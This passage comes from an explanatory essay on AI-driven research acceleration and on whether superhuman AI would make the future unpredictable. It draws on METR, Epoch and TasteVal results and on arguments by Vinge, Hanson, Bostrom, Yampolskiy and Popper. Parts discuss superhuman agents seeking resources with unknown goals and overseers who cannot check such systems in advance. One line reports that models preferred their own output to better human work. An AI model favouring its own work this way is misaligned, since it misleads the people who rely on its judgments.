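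METR changed its tasks over time, partly because the old ones had become too easy for models, and this may account for some of the difference. In January it found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

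*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But the leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this effect exaggerates growth only before that date and cannot explain why the doubling time has since become shorter. If anything, it strengthens the evidence that the recent speed-up is real.

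The larger limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while real work is messier. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 percent of real tasks lasting two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is somewhere near that range, or around a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Using a threshold of 80 percent success instead of 50, the writer Ramez Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

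If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant tenfold gap means a delay of only about a year, and a 33-fold gap about a year and a half. A growing gap would be much stronger evidence that METR's trend does not hold for real work. Naam reports that the gap is growing, but the evidence is only four months of data from one company. OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

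Models do noticeably worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI ran a broader test using tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which Epoch graded by the standards it applies to people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.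 They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two of Anthropic's models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent in that test, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters at work. But Epoch's tasks differ from building a leading model, and a model could speed up AI research considerably without being able to do any one employee's whole job.

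### Choosing which experiments to run

The previous section's main objection to an explosion in software alone was that researchers need chips to run experiments. The ability to learn as much from half as many experiments eases that constraint, just as extra chips would. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this ability separately from coding in *TasteVal*.

Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or fitting a model to human preferences. The person or AI being tested described experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them on a single chip, with at most 40 hours of chip time. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 20 hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

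Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3, although the 95 percent interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn then looked at how good the models' final results were, regardless of how quickly the models reached them. The leading models' results had doubled relative to the expert's every 14.6 months, with no clear change of pace. Models have therefore become much quicker at matching the expert's result, but their lead at the end of the 40 hours has grown no faster than before.

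| Measure in TasteVal | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to match the expert | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

The models did this by tuning and combining existing methods. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 percent combined published methods and 20 percent followed existing recipes. The result may therefore reflect the limit of 40 hours on one chip more than a lack of originality in AI.

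The problems were also unusually tidy, because every experiment produced a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also did not test the choice of which problems are worth solving, where the evidence is less favourable to AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

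When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste is enough to keep progress accelerating, rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that rapid gains seen for less than a year will continue, and that gains in experiments on one chip will carry over to the much larger experiments behind leading models. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate also depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large ones, because it treats only experiments near the size of the leading models as useful.

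### Faster progress at Anthropic

All of these tests measure what AI can do, but a model can be good at research tasks without speeding up its developer's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether progress has become faster.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

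The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods of calculation gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the lower figure could be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

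The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with no other change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. That explanation no longer fit once METR added Anthropic's recent internal models. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

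A deeper objection is that the scale may be uneven. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. If a point near the top of an index represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, scores can accelerate while ability grows at a steady rate. If the top points are harder to gain, scores can hide a real acceleration. Calculating the index differently doesn't remove this problem, but finding the same change in measures with natural units, such as hours of chip time, makes it less likely that the change is purely an artefact of the scale.

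METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20 percent without AI. METR called the estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers cannot check the reasoning behind this guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

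In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either figure, but the wording can still matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration of this kind.

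A doubled pace does not mean that acceleration will continue. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. Cunningham and colleagues still come closest to a direct estimate. They find that AI's effect on research is rising but remains below the level needed for a self-sustaining loop.

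### Other causes that would look the same

More money, more staff or a new training method could each make models improve faster. If a company had all of these and AI agents too, the faster improvement alone would not show how much the agents contributed.

Money is an obvious possible explanation for faster AI progress. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). This creates another feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute to improve AI further. That loop depends on customers spending more and factories making more chips, so it cannot go nearly as fast as one in software alone.

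Todd's figures also show how growth in an industry-wide total can speed up even if no company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company has revenue of 9 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. A curve drawn through the best models of several companies can steepen for the same reason when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

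A company can spend extra compute on bigger training runs or on more experiments. More experiments should lead to better algorithms, as should a larger staff or AI agents that do good research. Faster improvement in a company's algorithms would therefore not show which of these was responsible.

In the growth equation from the previous section, part of the usual yearly growth in companies' research input only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. With λ at 0.6, as in the worked example, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as much input as the usual trend would supply, since 2^(1/0.6) ≈ 3.2. Modest hiring alone could not supply that much. It would take a large rise in both staff and compute, or AI that did the work of many extra researchers. METR saw Anthropic's headcount and compute data and still attributed most of the change to AI, which is a reason to take its guess seriously.

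New training methods may be the hardest cause to rule out. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused on both fields, and computers can check the answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. A company can get a temporary burst of progress by moving compute into such training. Raising the share of its compute used this way from 1 percent to 50 percent is a fiftyfold increase, but the share can then at most double. After that, compute for the method can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute.

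The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Jaffe and Sherburn's break came in December 2025, soon after the faster period in METR's assessment began. In the simple model of a software loop, progress speeds up gradually; in the worked example, each doubling took only 7 percent less time than the one before. A sudden drop in doubling time from 14 months to 3 looks more like the result of a new method, or of models becoming reliable enough to use a skill they already partly had. That gain in reliability could still start a feedback loop if models became useful to researchers rather suddenly.

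Each explanation leads to different expectations about what comes next, and about what a company's internal records should contain.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Progress speeds up when compute grows faster than its trend | Monthly compute for experiments and for training |
| More staff | Progress speeds up after hiring, including on teams that use little AI | Headcount and results by team |
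| New training methods | Gains are largest where answers are checkable, then level off | Scores on tasks that need judgment, before and after the change |
| AI help that has levelled off | The pace rises once and stays at its new level | The pace over several generations of models |
| A self-sustaining loop | The pace keeps rising with each generation, even when staff and compute do not | Progress per unit of staff and compute, over several generations |

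A year of data is too little to tell the last two patterns apart, because they look identical at first. An experiment could show AI's contribution sooner. A company could randomly assign some research teams to use last year's models for a few months, then compare how much each group improved training efficiency, rather than how much code it wrote. METR's difficulty with its developer trials suggests that many researchers would refuse to take part or would save their best tasks for later. The company would also have to slow down part of its own research while its competitors carried on.

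Publishing records of staff and compute would cost less than running an experiment and would rule out some explanations. But competitors would also learn how a company spends its resources, and Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers.

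## Whether superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable

If an intelligence explosion happened, people would live alongside minds far more capable than their own. Vinge thought that foresight would fail at that point. His argument does not depend on how fast progress would be:

1. Once superhuman minds exist, they will drive events.
2. People cannot model a mind more intelligent than their own.
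3. People therefore cannot foresee what happens after such minds arrive.

Vinge encountered the problem when he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalled that the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, reproduces a mid-1990s interview in which Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman machines to the rise of humans among the animals, and called what followed "completely unknowable". He often used a goldfish to make the point, as in a 2008 interview republished by Orban in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, where he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

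Two contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion doubted that superhuman minds would drive events. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, observed that people and bacteria can both be called the Earth's dominant species, and that superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche where they hardly compete with people. The philosopher Max More thought that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and so would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

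In reply, Vinge accepted that humans and superhumans might coexist. But he had argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that anyone who forgoes it only lets someone else get it first. If so, slow institutions would delay the change but not prevent it. Producing most new technology would be enough for superhuman minds to upset people's forecasts, even if they did not control everything.

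### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The usual argument that people cannot model a superior mind uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky, in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave it as the reasoning behind the strong Event Horizon claim. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves, so if you play worse, you cannot always know where it will move.

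A weak player can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, so someone who knows only the ratings can estimate the likely result.

Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As a program gets better at chess, people become less sure of its exact moves and more sure that it will win. To show how this differs from ordinary ignorance, the article compares Deep Blue with a hypothetical program called RandomBlue. You estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play rather badly.

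If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized, and your chances are worse than you believed. The same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what a person has to know to make this kind of prediction. His example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. To do so, he must know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

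LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* applies the same reasoning to superintelligence: if people can predict its goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if they don't know how. This refutes the claim that people could know nothing about the future after such a machine arrives. But the argument is less reassuring than the chess example suggests, for three reasons.

The rules of chess set the players' goal, but people may not know what a superhuman AI is trying to do. Even when an onlooker knows that both players want to win, this helps predict the winner only if one player is clearly stronger. If two programs are equally strong, the onlooker can predict neither the moves nor the winner, and a world with several competing superhuman systems might be like that.

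Finally, nothing that happens on a chessboard affects anyone outside the game, whereas in the real world, how an outcome is reached can affect other people. A passenger can correctly predict arriving at the airport without predicting whether the driver will hit a cyclist on the way. Yampolskiy (2019) notes in *Unpredictability of AI* that there are endlessly many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most are unsafe or have bad side effects.

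### Whether people would know its goals

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom proposed predicting the future from the goals of superintelligences. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what they value. Because a superintelligence would be very good at reshaping the world to suit its values, a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which world each would lead to. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", meaning that once events are on a track towards one of these worlds, they follow it to the end.

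He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many independent, competing agents, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, a seller that regularly charges less than its costs will run out of resources, however clever it is.

Bostrom admitted that knowing the values might not reveal much detail about the future. A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible in the universe might still be unable to work out what physical arrangement would produce it, or imagine what living there would be like. He also accepted that a serious mistake could give the machine values its creators did not intend. In that case, the track hypothesis would fail at its first step, because a list of people's values would not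 include the machine's.

Watching an AI's behaviour may not reveal its goals either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who has records of an AI's past decisions but cannot see its internal model of the world, and who wants to predict what it will do when circumstances change. The AI is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer has to find an alternative that the AI would prefer under every internal model that fits the records.

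Suppose a delivery robot has always taken the bridge rather than the tunnel or the ferry. Until now the bridge has been both the fastest and the safest route, so an observer cannot tell which quality the robot selects for. Then ice makes the bridge dangerous, though still fastest, and the tunnel becomes the safest route. The robot will take the bridge if it chooses the fastest route and the tunnel if it chooses the safest. If the ferry is both slower and more dangerous than the tunnel, the observer can rule it out, but cannot predict which of the other two routes the robot will take, even with more records from ice-free days.

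Predicting an agent's behaviour from its goals is most reliable when many different goals would lead to the same behaviour. For example, almost any long-term project needs energy and materials, so people could expect a superhuman agent to seek them even if its goals were unknown. But they could not infer from this how it would treat anyone in its way.

### Goldfish, insects and grandmasters

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not because they are too far below people on a single scale of intelligence. People have language, logic and theories of computation, which are general enough to describe minds unlike their own. If understanding the best new minds took new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to people. He also pointed out that groups already understand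 and manage systems too complex for any one person.

In a 1998 post to the Extropians email list, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the analogy, arguing that even insects predict people fairly well at the level of detail that concerns them. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, sensibly, since some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off people for a very long time. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding it.

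His examples are species that survived, so they make insects seem better at prediction than they are. A butterfly's instincts help it escape from a child with a net, but it cannot tell when a farmer is about to plough up its meadow. Insects can thus fail to predict the human behaviour that matters most to them.

Hanson's claim that people could learn a superior mind's concepts now has some experimental support. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a study of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by learning only from games against itself. The researchers found patterns inside the program that were absent from human play and turned them into puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better than they had at the start.

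The grandmasters might have learned more with more time, but the method also favoured concepts that people could grasp. The researchers looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form, and kept only those they could teach to another AI. The study shows that people can learn some superhuman ideas in chess, at least when they are already among the best players in the world. It doesn't show that they could learn all of them, or learn them before the program used them, and predicting a move is much harder than understanding it once someone has explained it.

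Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He could imagine a creature whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's but which drew on extraordinarily good intuition, much as people rely on mental processes they are not aware of. He was ready to defend only his milder claim, that progress would become harder to understand.

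That September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly persuaded him not to take "unknowable" literally. Nine days later Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. The complaint is fair. The milder claim is easy to accept, but it sets no limit on what people could predict, so it cannot support the conclusion that they could foresee nothing.

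Vinge also agreed that how the change looked would depend on the observer. In another message, he wrote that someone who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon than a singularity. Bostrom (1997) had made a similar point on a mailing list a year earlier. He wrote that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it does not occur for anyone who finds a way to make a meaningful prediction.

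### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the Deep Blue argument into a general proof. He defined unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that an intelligent system will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. He argued that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

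The proof works only if the person makes the prediction without help and in time to use it. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that someone could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This would take far too long to be useful, but it means that people lack the time and computing power to make the prediction, not the ability to follow the steps. Someone with a second copy of a program might also predict the original's moves by running the copy first. A person's prediction horizon therefore depends partly on their tools.

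Vinge's Principle also does not apply where people already know the best play. Nobody can surprise a competent player of noughts and crosses with a better strategy, because none exists.

People who cannot predict every decision a superhuman intelligence makes might still predict most of them, or their combined effect. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and that people can usually foresee how a physical process will turn out without knowing what each atom will do. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer worlds whose exact behaviour nobody can calculate by a shortcut, but whose large-scale behaviour can still be predicted with a simpler model.

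Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes a person's beliefs, which statisticians call Bayesian surprise. If an onlooker sees one move and raises their estimate of Deep Blue's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent, the surprise is about 0.53 bits. As a rough guide, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. He gives no data for this, but if it is right, prediction would get steadily worse as machines improved, rather than suddenly becoming impossible when they overtook people.

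Yampolskiy's proof has a narrower use in AI safety. It implies that nobody can approve a superhuman system by checking in advance everything it will do. People would have to rely on what they know about the system's design and goals, and Yampolskiy concludes that they could make AI safer but never completely safe.

### How small errors could hide what comes next

An intelligence explosion could also make the future unpredictable even if people understood every mind involved. In some processes, tiny errors about the present grow into huge errors about the future. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom grows about 240-million-fold, to the size of the disks, so nobody can predict where the ball will go next.

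A superhuman mind might predict further ahead than people can, but there would still be a limit to how far. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out the argument that past a certain point extra intelligence brings little benefit, because errors accumulate until anyone's predictions become unreliable.

The growth model of the software loop is sensitive to small errors in a different way. In that model, the speed of the explosion depends on λ − β, the amount by which the benefit of extra researchers exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 6 months, each later doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before, and the model diverges after

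6 / (1 − 2^−(λ−β)) months

| λ − β | Length of second doubling | Software 1,000 times as efficient | Model diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.8 months | 4.3 years | 14.7 years |
| 0.1 | 5.6 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.4 | 4.5 months | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |

When λ − β is small, halving it roughly doubles the time to divergence. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the model diverges after 7.5 years. It diverges after 5.1 years if β is actually 0.45, and after 14.7 years if β is 0.55. A 10 percent error in β can thus move the date by about seven years.

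Real estimates are much less certain than that. Davidson and Houlden put r, the ratio of λ to β, between 0.4 and 3.6. With λ still at 0.6, the model diverges in just under two years if r is 3.6 and never diverges if r is 0.4.

Watching the process begin would not help much to predict when it will diverge. When λ − β is 0.05 rather than 0.1, the second doubling takes only about six days longer, but divergence comes more than seven years later. No current measure of software efficiency could detect a six-day difference, since the estimates Tadepalli pooled differ by a factor of more than ten.

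Unlike the pinball player, an observer of this process would get better at predicting it over time. After ten doublings, the next would take 4.2 months if λ − β were 0.05, 3 months if it were 0.1, and 11 days if it were 0.4. The observer could easily tell these cases apart, but in the fastest one only about seven weeks would remain before divergence, and physical limits or a shortage of chips would interrupt the process before then.

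Nearer milestones are easier to forecast. The date when software becomes 1,000 times as efficient differs by only about seven months between the two slower cases. Someone using this model could therefore make a reasonable plan for the next few years without knowing whether or when an explosion would follow.

### Predictions that would survive

The safest predictions are about what no mind could do. Nielsen's examples include sending signals faster than light and making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Physicists discovered in 1982 that such copying is impossible, using facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. In the same way, people could learn more about the limits on superhuman machines before building any. But physics rules out very little that matters in politics or daily life, and Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future institutions.

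People could still predict in broad terms what a system would do, to the extent that they knew its goals or that many different goals called for the same behaviour. They could reasonably expect a capable system to acquire resources and achieve its goals. Predictions of which inventions it would use, what side effects those would have, or which of several equally matched systems would win would be much less reliable. These may be the predictions that people most need to protect themselves.

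Even a vague forecast can be better than none. In July 1998, Hanson asked whether he could predict the year 2098 better than an ancestor in 1898 could have. He listed things to predict about that ancestor's descendants, such as their number, weight and lifespan. Hanson could do better by being less certain. Suppose the ancestor was 99 percent sure that the typical descendant would have an ordinary human weight, while Hanson, who knew that people might one day live as software, was only 80 percent sure. If the descendants turn out to be software, Hanson will have given the right answer up to 20 times the probability that his ancestor did.

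A few days later, Hanson asked why prediction should become especially hard after any particular date. Forecasts always get harder as they reach further ahead. He saw "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. In his formal comment on Vinge, he wrote that the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon.

Vinge's argument gives one reason to expect a special date. If superhuman minds arrived suddenly, people would lose much of their ability to predict new inventions at about the same time. If such minds arrived slowly, or surpassed people in one field after another, that ability would fade over years. Chislenko, another of the 1998 commenters, no longer expected a single break and thought the future was already unpredictable for most people.

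## How foresight could fade without a sudden break

Chislenko abandoned the idea of a single break after watching people replace one favourite measure of progress with another. They first tracked population growth, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by 1998 computer memory and speed. Each measure seemed to be the key to history while it was rising steeply, but growth in population and energy use had slowed, and people had turned to the next measure.

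Chislenko still expected periods of very fast growth in many areas, which would continue to be too fast for people to analyse or take part in without artificial help. He proposed calling the limit of their understanding a "Concept Horizon", which he preferred to "singularity" because a horizon depends on the observer, different people can reach it at different points, and they can never locate it. He thought most people had already reached theirs. Published forecasts of population, weather or oil prices might still be fairly accurate, but those numbers no longer described what drives civilisation, and nobody had a useful model of what does. As people and machines became smarter, the future would look about as confusing to most people as it already did.

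Chislenko allowed that large research organisations might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system and predict it better than anyone before them. A few people could therefore see further ahead even if most could no longer predict as far as they once did.

### A horizon that moves

The blogger Ben Wheatley reached a similar view by following AI news. In *Not a Singularity but an Event Horizon* (2022), he described a point "always ahead, yet getting ever closer" beyond which people can no longer predict what happens next. Where it lies depends on how closely someone follows the field. He had met software developers who were surprised that Google Translate could overlay translations on a camera image, a decade after the technology was first demonstrated. But he thought even someone who reads everything public has a limit, and wondered whether such a person might go to sleep fully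 informed and wake up surprised.

Wheatley's post is a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements. Being surprised by the morning's news is also weak evidence of a short horizon, because a person may fail to guess which AI products companies will announce overnight and still forecast correctly that image generators will be cheaper and better in two years.

In *A World of Views* (2014), Veitas and Weinbaum called the "brink of Singularity" more important and informative than any speculation about the singularity itself. They were comparing subjects of study, not dangers. Their term "intelligence expansion" covers both sudden explosions and gradual growth, and they traced this expansion back about 2.5 million years to the first toolmakers.

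They propose a feedback loop between understanding the world and changing it. People who model their surroundings better can change them more effectively, and the changed surroundings then require new models. Early farmers, for example, knew enough about plants and animals to settle in one place. As their settlements grew, they faced new problems, such as storing goods, managing waste and trading with strangers. Solving those problems produced knowledge that people used to expand the settlements further.

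Veitas and Weinbaum believed that this loop had reached a stage where people's models lag behind the changes they are meant to describe. People who act on unreliable models can destabilise society and make it still harder to predict. They also worried that clumsy responses to this fragility could make it worse, just as someone who protects an injured limb for too long may lose some of its normal movement and end up more vulnerable than before the injury. They hoped that a society with many different and adaptable worldviews would cope better than one with a fixed order.

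Whether the lag grows depends on how fast a system changes and how fast people can study it. If a city's planners need two years to survey its traffic, and traffic patterns last ten years, the survey is useful for eight years. If the patterns last only three years, it is useful for one. But if the planners also learn to finish in six months, it is useful for two and a half. Veitas and Weinbaum pointed to financial markets and the global economy as systems that had become less predictable, but they did not measure either speed.

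A more recent source, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), written mostly in 2025, treats projections of technology and society as plausible for about five years, because plans, habits and institutions take time to change. After 2030 projections become "increasingly murky", since events in 2035 will depend on those in 2030, and events in 2040 on those in 2035. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, might also arrive at any moment. This is a judgment about how far ahead people can see now, and it would be evidence that foresight is fading only if careful people could once see further.

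### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The best-known argument that people cannot foresee new knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He used it against theories, Marxism above all, that claimed to have found laws of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his reasoning from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
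2. Nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second step was convincing on its own, because people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. He also claimed to have proved logically that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

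The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold one of Popper's examples in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the predictor describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The predictor has now invented the wheel, so nobody else can invent it later. MacIntyre restricted the argument to radically new concepts. Anyone who knew about birds and machines could predict a flying machine, because it only combined two familiar ideas.

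Lacking a single concept can prevent people from predicting many later developments. MacIntyre argued that nobody could rationally have predicted the proof by Alan Turing in the 1930s that underlies much of computer science. If so, nobody could have predicted the later work on computers that depended on it.

MacIntyre also tried to prove that the future of mathematics is unpredictable. He imagined a program that identifies some of the unproved statements mathematicians will prove within ten years, and he thought a theorem by the logician Alonzo Church ruled it out. But Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that sorts every statement correctly into provable and unprovable. A program that identifies only some of the provable ones, or gives odds, does not need such a procedure.

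Popper's version has a similar weakness, according to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody has it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, students by definition can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but they might still get every question right. People can also foresee an invention in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some predicted television without knowing how to build one.

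The first point makes little practical difference, since hardly anyone expects discovery to stop, and the critic doesn't either. The second matters more, because a government can prepare for cheap, powerful batteries without knowing their chemistry. Popper himself limited his conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge, and accepted predictions of what will happen under given conditions.

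Popper's argument shows that foresight has a limit, because discoveries can ruin forecasts. But it applied just as well in the Stone Age, so it doesn't establish the gradual view's claim that the limit is getting closer. Foresight erodes only if such discoveries become more frequent or more damaging. Suppose that discoveries capable of ruining a certain forecast come at random, on average once every 20 years. The forecast then has an even chance of surviving for about 14 years. If the discoveries start to come once every 10 years on average, it has an even chance of surviving for only about 7.

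The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the link between the growth of knowledge and changes in society as growing steadily stronger, which may be a reason to expect foresight to fade gradually. If a larger share of what happens to people depends on recent discoveries, a limit on prediction that once affected mainly scientists will affect nearly everyone. But the entry gives no measurement of this trend, and Popper did not argue that foresight is getting worse.

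### Inventions that combine

An invention that needs no new concept can still be hard to foresee, because there are so many ways to put existing things together. A columnist for The Independent made this point in the 1990s, writing that hundreds of existing technologies could combine in "millions or billions of ways". A simple count supports him:

| Technologies available | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three | Possible groups of four |
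|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44,850 | 4.5 million | 331 million |
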